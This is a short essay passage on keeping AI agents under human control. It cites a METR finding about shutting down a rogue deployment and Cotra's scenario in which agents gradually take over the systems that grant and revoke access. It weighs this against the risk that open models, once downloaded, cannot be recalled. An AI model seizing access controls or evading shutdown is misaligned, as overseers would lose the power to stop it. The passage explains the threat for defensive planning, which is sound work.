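In METR's finding, the company could shut down a rogue deployment because it still controlled the machines on which the agents ran. In Cotra's scenario, a company could gradually lose this control as agents take over the systems that grant and revoke access. To prevent that, a company can ensure that people hold the final power to stop its agents, through systems that no agent can change. It can also rehearse a shutdown to find out how long it takes to respond.

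LeCun and Buterin have reason to worry about leaving such power with a few companies. On the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), LeCun calls concentrated control of AI "a much bigger danger than everything else". If one company or its agents went wrong, outsiders with capable models could defend themselves, as Hugging Face did with an open model in July.

A company can switch off agents that run on its own machines, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. If a deviant runs on an outsider's computer, defenders have to protect each target separately by fixing flaws, blocking connections and replacing stolen passwords.
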